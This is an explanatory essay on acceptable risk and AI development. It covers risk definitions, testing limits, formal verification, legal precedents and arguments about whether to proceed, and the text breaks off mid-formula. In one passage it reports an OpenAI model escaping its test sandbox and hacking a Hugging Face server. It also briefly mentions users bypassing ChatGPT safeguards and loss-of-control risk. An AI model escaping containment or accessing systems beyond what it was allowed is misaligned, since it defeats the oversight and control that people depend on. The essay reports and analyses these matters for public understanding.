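# Whether any technology can be risk-free, and how acceptable risk is judged in AI development

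## What do "risk", "safe" and "acceptable" mean, and who says that nothing is risk-free?

Acceptable risk is an old subject in engineering, medicine and law. An acceptable risk is one that a given decision-maker is prepared to take, in a given context and for given benefits. Bridges, drugs and aeroplanes all sometimes kill people, so somebody has to decide how much danger to tolerate. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI). People who defend building more capable AI systems often respond to worries about harm by pointing out that nothing is risk-free. How well that response answers the worries depends on what the speaker means by "risk", "safe" and "acceptable".

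### Who says it

In an October 2026 interview with Politico, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman was asked how his company's view of new AI rules differed from Anthropic's. He replied that society should accept "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*). Altman would not give up broad access to AI in return for a world with no major hacks, no misuse and "zero scams", because he thought people would do far more good than harm with the technology. He said society should "accept bounded risks, accept risks that we understand in exchange for the benefits", but he excluded what he called "the really catastrophic risk".

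In Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI benefits warrant accepting some risks* (2026), Altman compares this with the position of people who want a single laboratory in San Francisco to hold the technology and "dole out the benefits", which he calls "a completely unacceptable trade-off". In this argument, having zero scams would mean that most people lose direct access to AI, and Altman counts that loss as a serious harm in its own right. This is probably the best part of the argument, because if nothing is risk-free, restricting AI is not risk-free either.

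A few weeks earlier, Altman had talked about accidents rather than misuse at Dreamforce, a conference held in San Francisco by the software company Salesforce. "Some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology," he said, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026), and he cited the US agencies that regulate flying and investigate crashes as examples to follow. During a test, one of OpenAI's models had already broken out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and hacked into a server belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman called this the worst accident OpenAI had seen, according to Constantin's *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says* (2026).

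In the same conversation, Altman was "very confident" that the industry could "do this safely", a remark that gave Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Sam Altman 'Confident' Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026) its headline. Bloomberg paraphrased "safely" as without significant harm to people at large, which is a weaker claim than "without accidents". There would be a contradiction only if he meant the stronger claim.

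In November 2026, Donald Trump came close to saying that nothing is risk-free. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *特朗普称AI风险可控 不介意设监管护栏但不愿落后中国* (2026), the US president was asked on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* whether the country should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China. He answered that the dangers were manageable, and was open to guardrails provided they did not leave the United States a distant second. Calling a risk manageable is a claim about how far safeguards can reduce it. This is separate from Altman's claim that some harm will get past the safeguards and that the benefits are worth it, so either claim could be right even if the other is wrong.

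Safety engineers make a more careful version of the claim that nothing is risk-free. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025), Ibrahim Habli, who works on the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York, starts from the assumption that "rarely are complex technologies or interventions absolutely safe". He gives this as the reason for needing a definition of "safe" that real machines could meet, not as a defence of any product or company.

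### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a toxic chemical or an AI model's ability to find flaws in other people's software. Habli's example is a driving system that misreads a "slow down" sign in fog. A hazard may exist for years without hurting anybody.

Harm is the damage itself. Safety engineers traditionally counted injury and illness first and property second, and have more recently added psychological and environmental damage. Some writers on AI want to add discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. Habli leaves open whether these belong under "safety" or a broader heading of responsible AI, but wants developers to consider them either way. Safety engineers also distinguish harm by intent. They call unintended harm an accident and malicious harm a security event. The scams Altman mentions are security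 events, but by his account the Hugging Face break-in was an accident. The remedies differ because investigators can find and remove a design fault, while a swindler will look for a way around any new defence.

Risk is the chance of a harm taken together with how severe the harm would be. The usual way to take them together is to multiply, which gives the expected harm:

expected deaths per year = probability of an accident in a year × deaths if it happens

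Take two invented factories. Factory A has a 1-in-10 chance each year of an explosion that would kill ten people. Factory B has a one-in-a-million chance each year of a gas release that would kill a million. The sum comes out the same for both:

- Factory A: 0.1 × 10 = 1 expected death per year
- Factory B: 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1 expected death per year

Hardly anyone would treat the two factories as interchangeable. Factory A has about a 65% chance of at least one explosion within ten years, so its owners and inspectors will probably learn how dangerous it is, and they can fix problems afterwards. Factory B will almost certainly run for a century without an explosion. It would very probably do so even if the engineers were badly wrong and the true chance were one in ten thousand a year, which would mean a hundred expected deaths a year instead of one. A clean record at Factory B is therefore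 poor evidence that the engineers' estimate is right. Altman's plan of learning from each accident, as aviation did, suits a technology that fails the way Factory A does.

Multiplying the probability of harm by its severity also leaves out who gets hurt. Factory A has one expected death whether the ten people at risk are well-paid staff who knew about the danger or children at the school next door. Nor does the figure show whether the damage can be undone. A bank can refund the victim of a scam, but a recipe for a dangerous virus can't be withdrawn once it is on the internet. A single number also doesn't show how much its author knew. Habli goes further and describes risk as a social construct, shaped by uncertainties that are hard to quantify, such as where an AI system's training data came from or what its users will do with it. The argument may not need that claim, since an explosion kills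 people whatever anyone thinks about it, but estimates of risk do rest on disputable choices about what to count.

Altman's two conditions look more sensible in this light, though neither limits expected harm. "Bounded" limits how severe the harm can be, which rules out Factory B however small the probability. "Risks that we understand" requires a reliable estimate of the risk. It is less clear whether AI can meet this second condition. Habli notes that developers often deliberately avoid tying a general-purpose model to a specific use, and that the businesses deploying it often cannot examine the model or its training data well enough to say how likely harm is.

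Three further terms describe different parts of a risk. To see how they differ, suppose that swindlers will try to use a new chatbot for 10,000 scams in a year, and that its safeguards will stop 9,000 of them.

- The residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place: 1,000 scams.
- The absolute risk is the whole risk that the system poses. For the chatbot as released, safeguards included, that is also 1,000 scams.
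- The marginal risk is what the system adds to the risk that would exist without it. If the swindlers would have carried out 950 of those scams with a rival's chatbot anyway, the new one adds only 50.

A company that wants to release the chatbot will prefer to talk about the 50, which is a fair measure of what this one release changes. But if every company reasons this way, each can truthfully report a small addition while the total stays large. Altman seems to see the problem. Constantin reports him saying at Dreamforce that no company should make its safety depend on what its rivals do.

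### Why "safe" does not mean "free of risk"

Habli defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Habli traces definitions that depend on what risk is acceptable to William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976). Lowrance distinguished measuring a risk, which is work for scientists, from judging whether it is acceptable, which is a matter of values on which scientists have no special authority. People tend to confuse the two. Lowrance considered a thing safe if its risks are acceptable, so calling it safe always involves a value judgement as well as a measurement.

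The idea has since become routine in engineering. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which two international standards bodies publish for the committees that write safety standards, also defines safety as the absence of intolerable risk. A product can meet that definition and still carry some residual risk.

Defining "safe" to allow some risk makes the word useful, because no staircase, painkiller or aeroplane is without any risk, and inspectors need a standard that some products pass and others fail. In February 2026, Josephine Teo, a government minister in Singapore, illustrated such a standard with an IKEA sofa that testers had jumped on perhaps 25,000 times without breaking it (Teo, 2026, *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*). A parent who buys the sofa knows that it will withstand children's jumping up to about that limit, though nobody has promised that it will last for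 ever. Teo argued that people who use AI have no comparable assurance yet, and that it is unreasonable to expect them to set safety conditions for themselves.

If "safe" means that the remaining risk is acceptable, an unchanged product can become unsafe because a regulator adopts a stricter standard. Worse, a company that judges its own products can call almost anything safe. Critics of AI companies have reason to worry about this, since a chief executive who is "very confident" of proceeding safely may be confident because the company's standard is lenient as much as because the risk is low.

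Habli argues that nobody should call a risk acceptable without saying "to whom and given what else". The people who would bear the risk, or representatives they trust, such as regulators, need a real part in the decision, and they need to see how the benefits and risks fall on different groups. Older industries have gone some way towards this. According to CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, government agencies in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation commonly define the acceptable level of risk by weighing a technology's advantages against the harm it may do, and developers then have to show that their products are safe enough. Companies in these industries still do much of the measuring, but they don't make the final decision about what counts as acceptable.

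### Three claims in one saying

People who say that nothing is risk-free may mean any of these:

1. No technology has zero risk.
2. Zero risk is the wrong standard to hold a technology to.
3. It is right to take this particular risk.

"No technology has zero risk" is a factual claim. Altman's remark about unavoidable accidents is an example of it, and Habli's assumption is a slightly weaker version because it uses the word "rarely". The claim applies equally to a kettle and a nuclear reactor, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

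The claim that zero risk is the wrong standard is a judgment about values, and it does not depend on the factual claim that nothing is risk-free. In the interview, Altman rejects a trade that would take away too much access and freedom, even if it really would stop the scams and hacks. Someone can also accept that accidents will always happen and still aim for zero. Air crash investigators do something like this when they treat each crash as the result of a fault to find and remove.

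Whether it is right to take a particular risk depends on how large the risk is, what the benefits are and who gets them, who bears the harm, and what the alternatives are. None of these facts follow from the saying that nothing is risk-free. Altman does offer a reason of this kind when he forecasts that good uses of AI will far outnumber bad ones, but that forecast needs evidence. The News International reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused the major AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A person can make that accusation while agreeing that nothing is risk-free and that zero risk is the wrong standard, because the dispute is over how large this risk is and who agreed to it.

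Applying Altman's exception for catastrophic risk also requires facts. A bicycle has no catastrophic risks, so it is easy to accept its small risks while refusing catastrophic ones. With advanced AI, the two may be harder to separate. At Dreamforce, Altman named "a loss of control accident" as one of the two big challenges ahead. If the chance of a catastrophic accident of that kind is above zero, refusing catastrophic risk means either not building the technology or saying how small the chance must be. In the remarks that Quiroz-Gutierrez and Reuters quote, Altman gives no such figure.

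## Can any technology be free of risk?

Some particular hazards can be removed entirely, and chemical engineers have built a design method on that fact, now called inherently safer design. In 1977 Trevor Kletz, of the British chemical company ICI, gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He advised engineers to remove hazards wherever feasible rather than rely on safety systems and procedures to control them, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012). A 1974 explosion that killed 28 people at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, inspired the lecture, according to AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities*.

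### Removing a hazard altogether

The gas that killed thousands of people at Bhopal, India, in 1984 came from a tank of methyl isocyanate. The factory made this chemical only to turn it into another product, and Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast* describes storing it as convenient but unnecessary. If the factory had used the chemical as fast as it made it, the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank. Within a year, many companies had cut or eliminated their stocks of such chemicals.

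A storage tank cannot leak if nobody builds it. But even without the tank at Bhopal, the pipe could still have leaked a few kilograms of toxic chemical, and substitutes often bring hazards of their own. Early household refrigerators used gases such as sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison people in their sleep. Around 1930 chemists replaced them with chlorofluorocarbons, which are not flammable and are not toxic at ordinary concentrations. More than forty years later, other chemists worked out that these gases destroy the ozone layer. Many of the next generation of refrigerants did not damage the ozone layer but trapped heat in the atmosphere, and some of the gases now replacing those are flammable.

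As far as anyone knows, no whole technology is free of risk, but particular hazards can be eliminated. "Nothing is risk-free" therefore doesn't answer someone who asks why a particular hazard has to be there. The same question applies to software. A program that only reads X-rays can miss a tumour, but it cannot write a scam email. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes a method that limits software in this way, in which researchers extract part of what a model has learned and rewrite it as ordinary, checkable code. The code can do less than the model, so less can go wrong, but it loses the generality that developers of general-purpose AI are selling.

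### Why testing cannot show that a risk is zero

Testing can't establish that a remaining hazard poses no risk, though the people responsible for it may believe they have eliminated the risk. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, using a formula that statisticians call the rule of three. At the time, some surgeons were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, from keyhole operations.

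Let p be the true chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent of one another, the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)^n. The question is how large p could be before such a clean run became surprising. By convention, statisticians draw the line at a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, which leaves:

p ≈ 3/n

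A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can be 95% confident only that the death rate is below about 1 in 100. After 3,000 such operations, the limit falls to about 1 in 1,000. More of them would lower it further, but no number would bring it to zero.

For a machine that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead of trials. Suppose the target is no more than one failure in a billion hours, the usual figure for the worst failures in airliners. By the rule of three, engineers would need to observe 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. They could run 10,000 copies at once and finish in 34 years if none failed. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

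Two papers from 1993 worked out what this means for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. They then looked for shortcuts, such as repairing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating from the improvement. In an experimental program they examined, the first few repairs cut failures from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. On that trend, however, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take hundreds of thousands of years.

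*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why software reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Testers first find the bugs that cause frequent failures, which leaves those that rarely cause them. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run to check for one.

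Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can show the failures to be independent without the same impossible amount of testing. They also had evidence against independence from an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independent versions would have. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every team to handle correctly.

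Littlewood and Strigini also express the limit as odds. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. Even odds on a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure. An engineer with good prior reasons to trust the program would need less testing, but then most of the confidence would come from those reasons and very little from the test.

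Neither paper shows that such reliable software cannot exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes out of service a year, until a large outage in January 1990. Butler and Finelli point out that software doesn't wear out, so a program with no mistakes would always do what its specification requires, but testing could not reveal that it had no mistakes. They also found that much less testing time is needed for a system that receives few inputs in use and can run through test inputs quickly. If it receives one input a month in use and ten a second in testing, sixteen days of testing would be enough. A company can likewise put a chatbot through millions of test conversations, though these count only to the extent that they resemble the ones users will have.

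### What a proof covers

Unlike testing, a mathematical proof can cover every possible input to a program. In formal verification, engineers write a specification of exactly what a program must do, then prove that the code meets it. A computer checks each step of the proof. One recent example is lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One of its theorems states that any data smaller than a gigabyte will come back unchanged after compression and decompression.

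*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me, April 2026) describes how its author set an AI agent to attack lean-zip. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory faults in the proved code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of the program that opens archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on.

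Proof checkers can have bugs too. On July 25, 2026, somebody published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Openwall (2026) reports that Lean's own checker and a separately written one called Nanoda both accepted it, and that three days passed before a programmer traced the false result to a bug in Lean. Lean's developers explained that a single malicious proof could exploit this bug together with an unrelated one in Nanoda. Separately written checkers may protect against honest mistakes, but an attacker can look for a weakness in each.

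Developers can repair faults like these, as Lean's developers have. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that better techniques could greatly reduce errors in proofs, but they saw a more fundamental problem in that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the world. They allowed that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood tasks, but they knew of no such tasks at the time. Compression now seems a fair candidate, since it is easy to state exactly what a compression program should do. Other candidates may follow, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) expects AI coding agents to make verification cheap enough for much of the software that AI systems run on. It concludes that verification can secure large parts of that software but "cannot eliminate all risks".

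Mathematics also limits safety verification. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that for any fixed and sound verification system, some cases contain more information than the system can handle, however much computing power it has. No single system can therefore certify everything that is safe, but engineers can still choose to build things simple enough to certify.

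### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the most ambitious attempt to extend proof from programs to their effects on the world. It proposes giving an AI system a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. One example is an AI system that makes DNA to order. The world model would relate molecular structures to disease, the specification would rule out sequences useful for making dangerous germs, and the verifier would check that the risk from each order stayed below a stated limit.

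The case against relying on tests alone is strong. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day. In the 1870s, about a quarter of new American bridges collapsed within the decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% a decade.

A "guaranteed safe" system can still carry some risk, because the definition allows for a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. Any such limit depends on the world model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of error at each of 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%. Raising it to 99% would require cutting the chance of error at each step to about 1 in 100,000.

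The critics mostly attack the world model. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but their proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the computer. By one analysis, perfect software would still have left about 80% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Biology is harder to model. In 2022 researchers simulated twenty minutes in the life of one very simple cell, but Dickson thinks predicting what a new virus would do to a person would take a simulation of the whole body over years.

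A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that nobody had proposed this. The proposals include narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. The objection seems right, so the narrower proposals are probably the most useful, but a machine that cannot make any pathogen on a list may still make one that isn't on it.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the three-part scheme only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong, though he still wants verification as one method among several. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) adds that an AI agent with badly mistaken assumptions about the world can pass the verifier and still act catastrophically.

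Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this. They reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, though it doesn't make them accurate. They also argue that an AI system could reliably carry out complicated plans only in a world that someone can model well. That is less convincing, because causing a disaster can take much less understanding than preventing one; a person can start a forest fire without knowing where it will spread.

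Work since then has had narrower targets. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he says he dropped a plan to fund specialised AI for the programme because he now expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections in systems such as power grids and water supplies. The programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". By May 2026, its new director, Ammann, considered timely international agreement on this less likely (*Safeguarded AI*). Ammann also expects that as machines take over the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will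 have to check carefully.

### When the law required zero

American food law once tried to require zero risk. Under the Delaney Clause of 1958, no food additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals at any dose. Congress extended the rule to colourings in 1960. The clause is attractive because it spares officials from deciding how many cancers are acceptable and gives manufacturers nothing to bargain over.

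The weakness of the Delaney Clause, which banned additives found to cause cancer in people or animals, became clear as chemists learned to detect ever smaller traces of a substance and toxicologists learned to estimate very small risks. In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to approve a dye called Orange No. 17 for cosmetics after estimating the lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 19 billion. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the law allowed no exception for trivial risks. The clause also covered some pesticide residues in processed food, where it could keep out a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while older and more dangerous ones stayed in use. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty" that they would cause no harm.

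The Delaney Clause still applies to additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a dye used in sweets, cakes and some medicines, because high doses had caused cancer in male rats. The agency said the dye did this through a hormonal process specific to rats, and that the available evidence did not show a danger to people, but the clause still required it to withdraw approval. The ban may have done little harm, since the dye has substitutes. The same rule would be much harder to defend for a cancer drug, and Congress never applied it to drugs in general.

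In 1980, the Supreme Court considered what "safe" means in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the permitted level in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. It reasoned that no level of a carcinogen was known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could achieve. The Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, said that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and observed that few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. Before lowering the limit, the agency had to show that the existing level posed a significant risk.

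Stevens wrote, for example, that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. He left the agency to judge the risks between these two, and did not require scientific certainty. The decision still disadvantaged workers, because it put the burden of proof on the regulator. The agency did not bring back the limit of one part per million until 1987, seven years later, this time with estimates of the deaths it would prevent.

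### Zero as a goal

In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, the long-term goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. The policy never made zero deaths a condition for driving, and Swedes kept using their roads while engineers changed them.

Drivers will always make mistakes, so the engineers tried to make those mistakes survivable. They put cable barriers down the middle of busy rural roads to prevent head-on crashes and replaced crossroads with roundabouts, where cars collide at lower speeds. They based speed limits on what a human body can withstand, which means about 30 km/h where cars mix with pedestrians. Part of the responsibility for a death therefore passed from the driver to the road's designers.

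In 1997, 541 people died on Swedish roads. The government aimed to halve road deaths by 2007 and missed by a wide margin, but by the early 2020s the toll had fallen to between 200 and 230 a year. Safer cars account for some of the fall, and countries without such a policy also improved, so it is hard to say how much the goal achieved. Sweden could also learn from failures along the way, because road accidents, like the failures at Factory A, are frequent and small.

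## If nothing is risk-free, does it follow that AI development should go ahead?

Swedes knew that driving would never be free of risk, and they went on driving while engineers rebuilt the roads. People who say that nothing is risk-free often want a similar conclusion about AI. Their argument runs in four steps:

1. Nothing is free of risk.
2. So the mere fact that something carries some risk is not enough reason to reject it.
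3. AI development carries some risk.
4. Therefore AI development should go ahead.

This argument is invalid, meaning that its conclusion can be false even when its premises are true. From the late 1950s, doctors gave pregnant women a sedative called thalidomide for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 babies. The first three steps are still true if thalidomide replaces AI, but nobody would conclude that doctors should have kept prescribing it for morning sickness.

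The first three steps support the weaker conclusion that nobody should reject AI development merely because it carries some risk. There may still be other reasons to reject it, such as the size of the risk. "Some risk" covers both a one-in-a-billion chance of a headache and a nine-in-ten chance of a massacre. If the full argument worked, it would justify a risk of any size.

### The missing premises

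Doctors still prescribe thalidomide, now for a painful complication of leprosy and for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The drug is as dangerous to an unborn child as it was when doctors prescribed it for morning sickness. But morning sickness usually passes without treatment, and the drug permanently harmed the children of women who took it. Cancer patients may gain years of life, often have few other options, and take most of the risk themselves, under programmes that require contraception and pregnancy tests.

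To complete the argument for AI, its defenders need premises about the same matters:

- **Size:** the probability and severity of harm are below some stated level.
- **Benefits:** AI will bring enough good to outweigh a risk of that size.
- **Alternatives:** no other option, such as slower development, longer testing or narrower systems, offers a better balance.
- **Reversibility:** people could notice the harm in time to stop and repair it, or the chance of permanent harm is small enough to bear.
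- **Distribution:** the people who may suffer the harm get a fair share of the benefits or a say in the decision.

Defenders of AI development most easily overlook how harms and benefits are distributed, because totals don't show it. In *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a polluting factory whose economic benefits to the whole country outweigh the damage to health. The neighbours bear all of that damage and receive only a small part of the benefits. Hansson argues that besides justifying the risk in general, somebody must justify exposing these particular people to it.

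### What the saying refutes

The saying that nothing is risk-free is a good answer to anyone who would allow AI only once it was free of risk. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz named this kind of mistake the "nirvana approach". In a passage that opens the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), he complained that economists were comparing existing institutions with "an ideal norm" instead of with "alternative real institutional arrangements". In a longer extract in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2016), he objected to people who look for gaps between the real and the ideal. Such a gap doesn't show that any available alternative would do better. According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, he was criticizing fellow economist Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that free markets spend too little on invention.

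Demsetz thought the nirvana approach encouraged three fallacies: that the grass is always greener, that lunch is free, and that people could be different. A critic of AI would commit them by assuming that a regulated industry must be safer, that safety requires no trade-offs, or that officials never make mistakes. Enthusiasts can commit them too, such as by comparing today's slow and clumsy regulators with an imagined superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that works exactly as intended.

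Prominent critics of AI development mostly object to the size of the risk and do not demand that it be zero. Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, sees "about a 50% chance" that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone, though he claims no precision for the figure. He calls for a pause now in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts the chance at one in three within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026), and asks companies to slow only their largest training runs. An Anthropic safety researcher puts it at more than 10% over the same period, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives no figure in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic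 researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), but sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". These people may be badly wrong about how large the risk is.

Their remedies also allow for some risk. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, wants guardrails like those on nuclear arms (RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026)), and arms control has never abolished nuclear weapons. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) takes nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as precedents. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomes calls at the United Nations for "pacing, coordination, and capacity-building". *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that even the AI company leaders Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Altman and Elon Musk now back calls to slow AI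 down, perhaps for self-serving reasons.

Calls for a ban come closer to demanding zero risk. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act without "waiting for another warning shot", and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, describes bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligence. But these proposals would leave most AI alone, much as Kletz advised chemical companies to do without a particular tank. A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 would lift its proposed ban if there were strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". "Safely" need not mean without any risk. But if no evidence would ever satisfy the signatories, their condition would amount to demanding zero risk, and it would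 be fair to reply that nothing is risk-free.

### The case for going ahead

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the classic defence of risk-taking in a 1979 essay, "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". Soon after it appeared, the nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and four days later he wrote to the magazine that had published the essay to deny that the accident refuted him. The discovery that accidents happen, he argued, "suggests that risk is part of life rather than the reverse" (Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*). He doubted that so many parts of life had become more dangerous at once, and suspected that attitudes had changed more than the dangers had.

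Wildavsky developed the argument in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988). Nobody can foresee all the dangers of a new technology, so people discover them by trying things and correcting their mistakes. If officials permit only trials that are guaranteed to be harmless, people will run few trials and learn little. Society will also lose whatever safety the technology would have brought. According to FEE, an American free-market foundation, Wildavsky's favourite example was jogging. Some joggers die of heart attacks while running, but regular exercise protects the heart, so a ban on jogging would probably cause more deaths than it prevented.

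Wildavsky also thought that wealth protects people. *Richer is Safer* (Wildavsky, 1980) notes that in the century after 1870, deaths from accident and disease fell as industry and wealth grew. *Reason* magazine's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous* quotes the lawyer Peter Huber's estimate that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. The magazine's reviewer adds that a rule costing consumers $50 million for each life it saves probably causes more deaths than it prevents, though nobody can identify the people who die as a result.

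Wealth and safety are linked, but Huber's figure probably overstates the effect of wealth, since good health also helps people earn more. Wealth also wasn't the only thing that made people safer after 1870. Governments built sewers and inspected food and factories, and much of that was the anticipation of danger that Wildavsky distrusted.

A more serious limit of trial and error is that it is a sensible way to learn only if the errors are likely to be small, as the philosopher Robert Goodin argued in a 1980 article on nuclear power. Wildavsky answered that many small, separate trials keep errors small, and he described trial and error as courting small dangers to lessen big ones. This is a strong argument for releasing modest AI systems and learning from their failures, but it does little to justify building a system whose first serious failure could leave nobody able to use the lesson.

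A second argument for going ahead is that protective measures create dangers of their own. Graham and Wiener, in *Risk versus Risk*, collected cases such as air-pollution controls that produce hazardous solid waste, and bans on chemicals that lead companies to use worse ones. They call the risk that a measure is meant to reduce the target risk, and any risk that it creates or increases a countervailing risk. They then sort countervailing risks by the kind of harm and by who suffers it. All four of their types can arise with AI:

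- **Risk offset (same harm, same people):** a company stops its model from finding software flaws so that hackers can't use it, but its customers' own engineers then miss flaws that other hackers exploit.
- **Risk substitution (different harm, same people):** a bank switches off its AI fraud detector because it wrongly freezes accounts, and its customers lose more money to thieves.
- **Risk transfer (same harm, different people):** safeguards that work best in English push swindlers towards victims who speak other languages.
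- **Risk transformation (different harm, different people):** a contractor for OpenAI paid workers in Kenya to label descriptions of violence and abuse so that chatbots would produce less of it, and some of the workers reported lasting distress.

Listing such risks helps people design better safeguards, but the method can be one-sided. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of the book, describes how many American environmentalists had come to see risk analysis as an obstacle to regulation. The legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz later objected that analysts look for a rule's unintended harms and ignore its unintended benefits. For instance, extra testing meant to catch dangerous behaviour in a model may also find ordinary bugs.

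A forceful recent argument for going ahead is based on what people would lose by waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI, argues that there is no "risk-free baseline" to return to, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

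His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might face only the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if:

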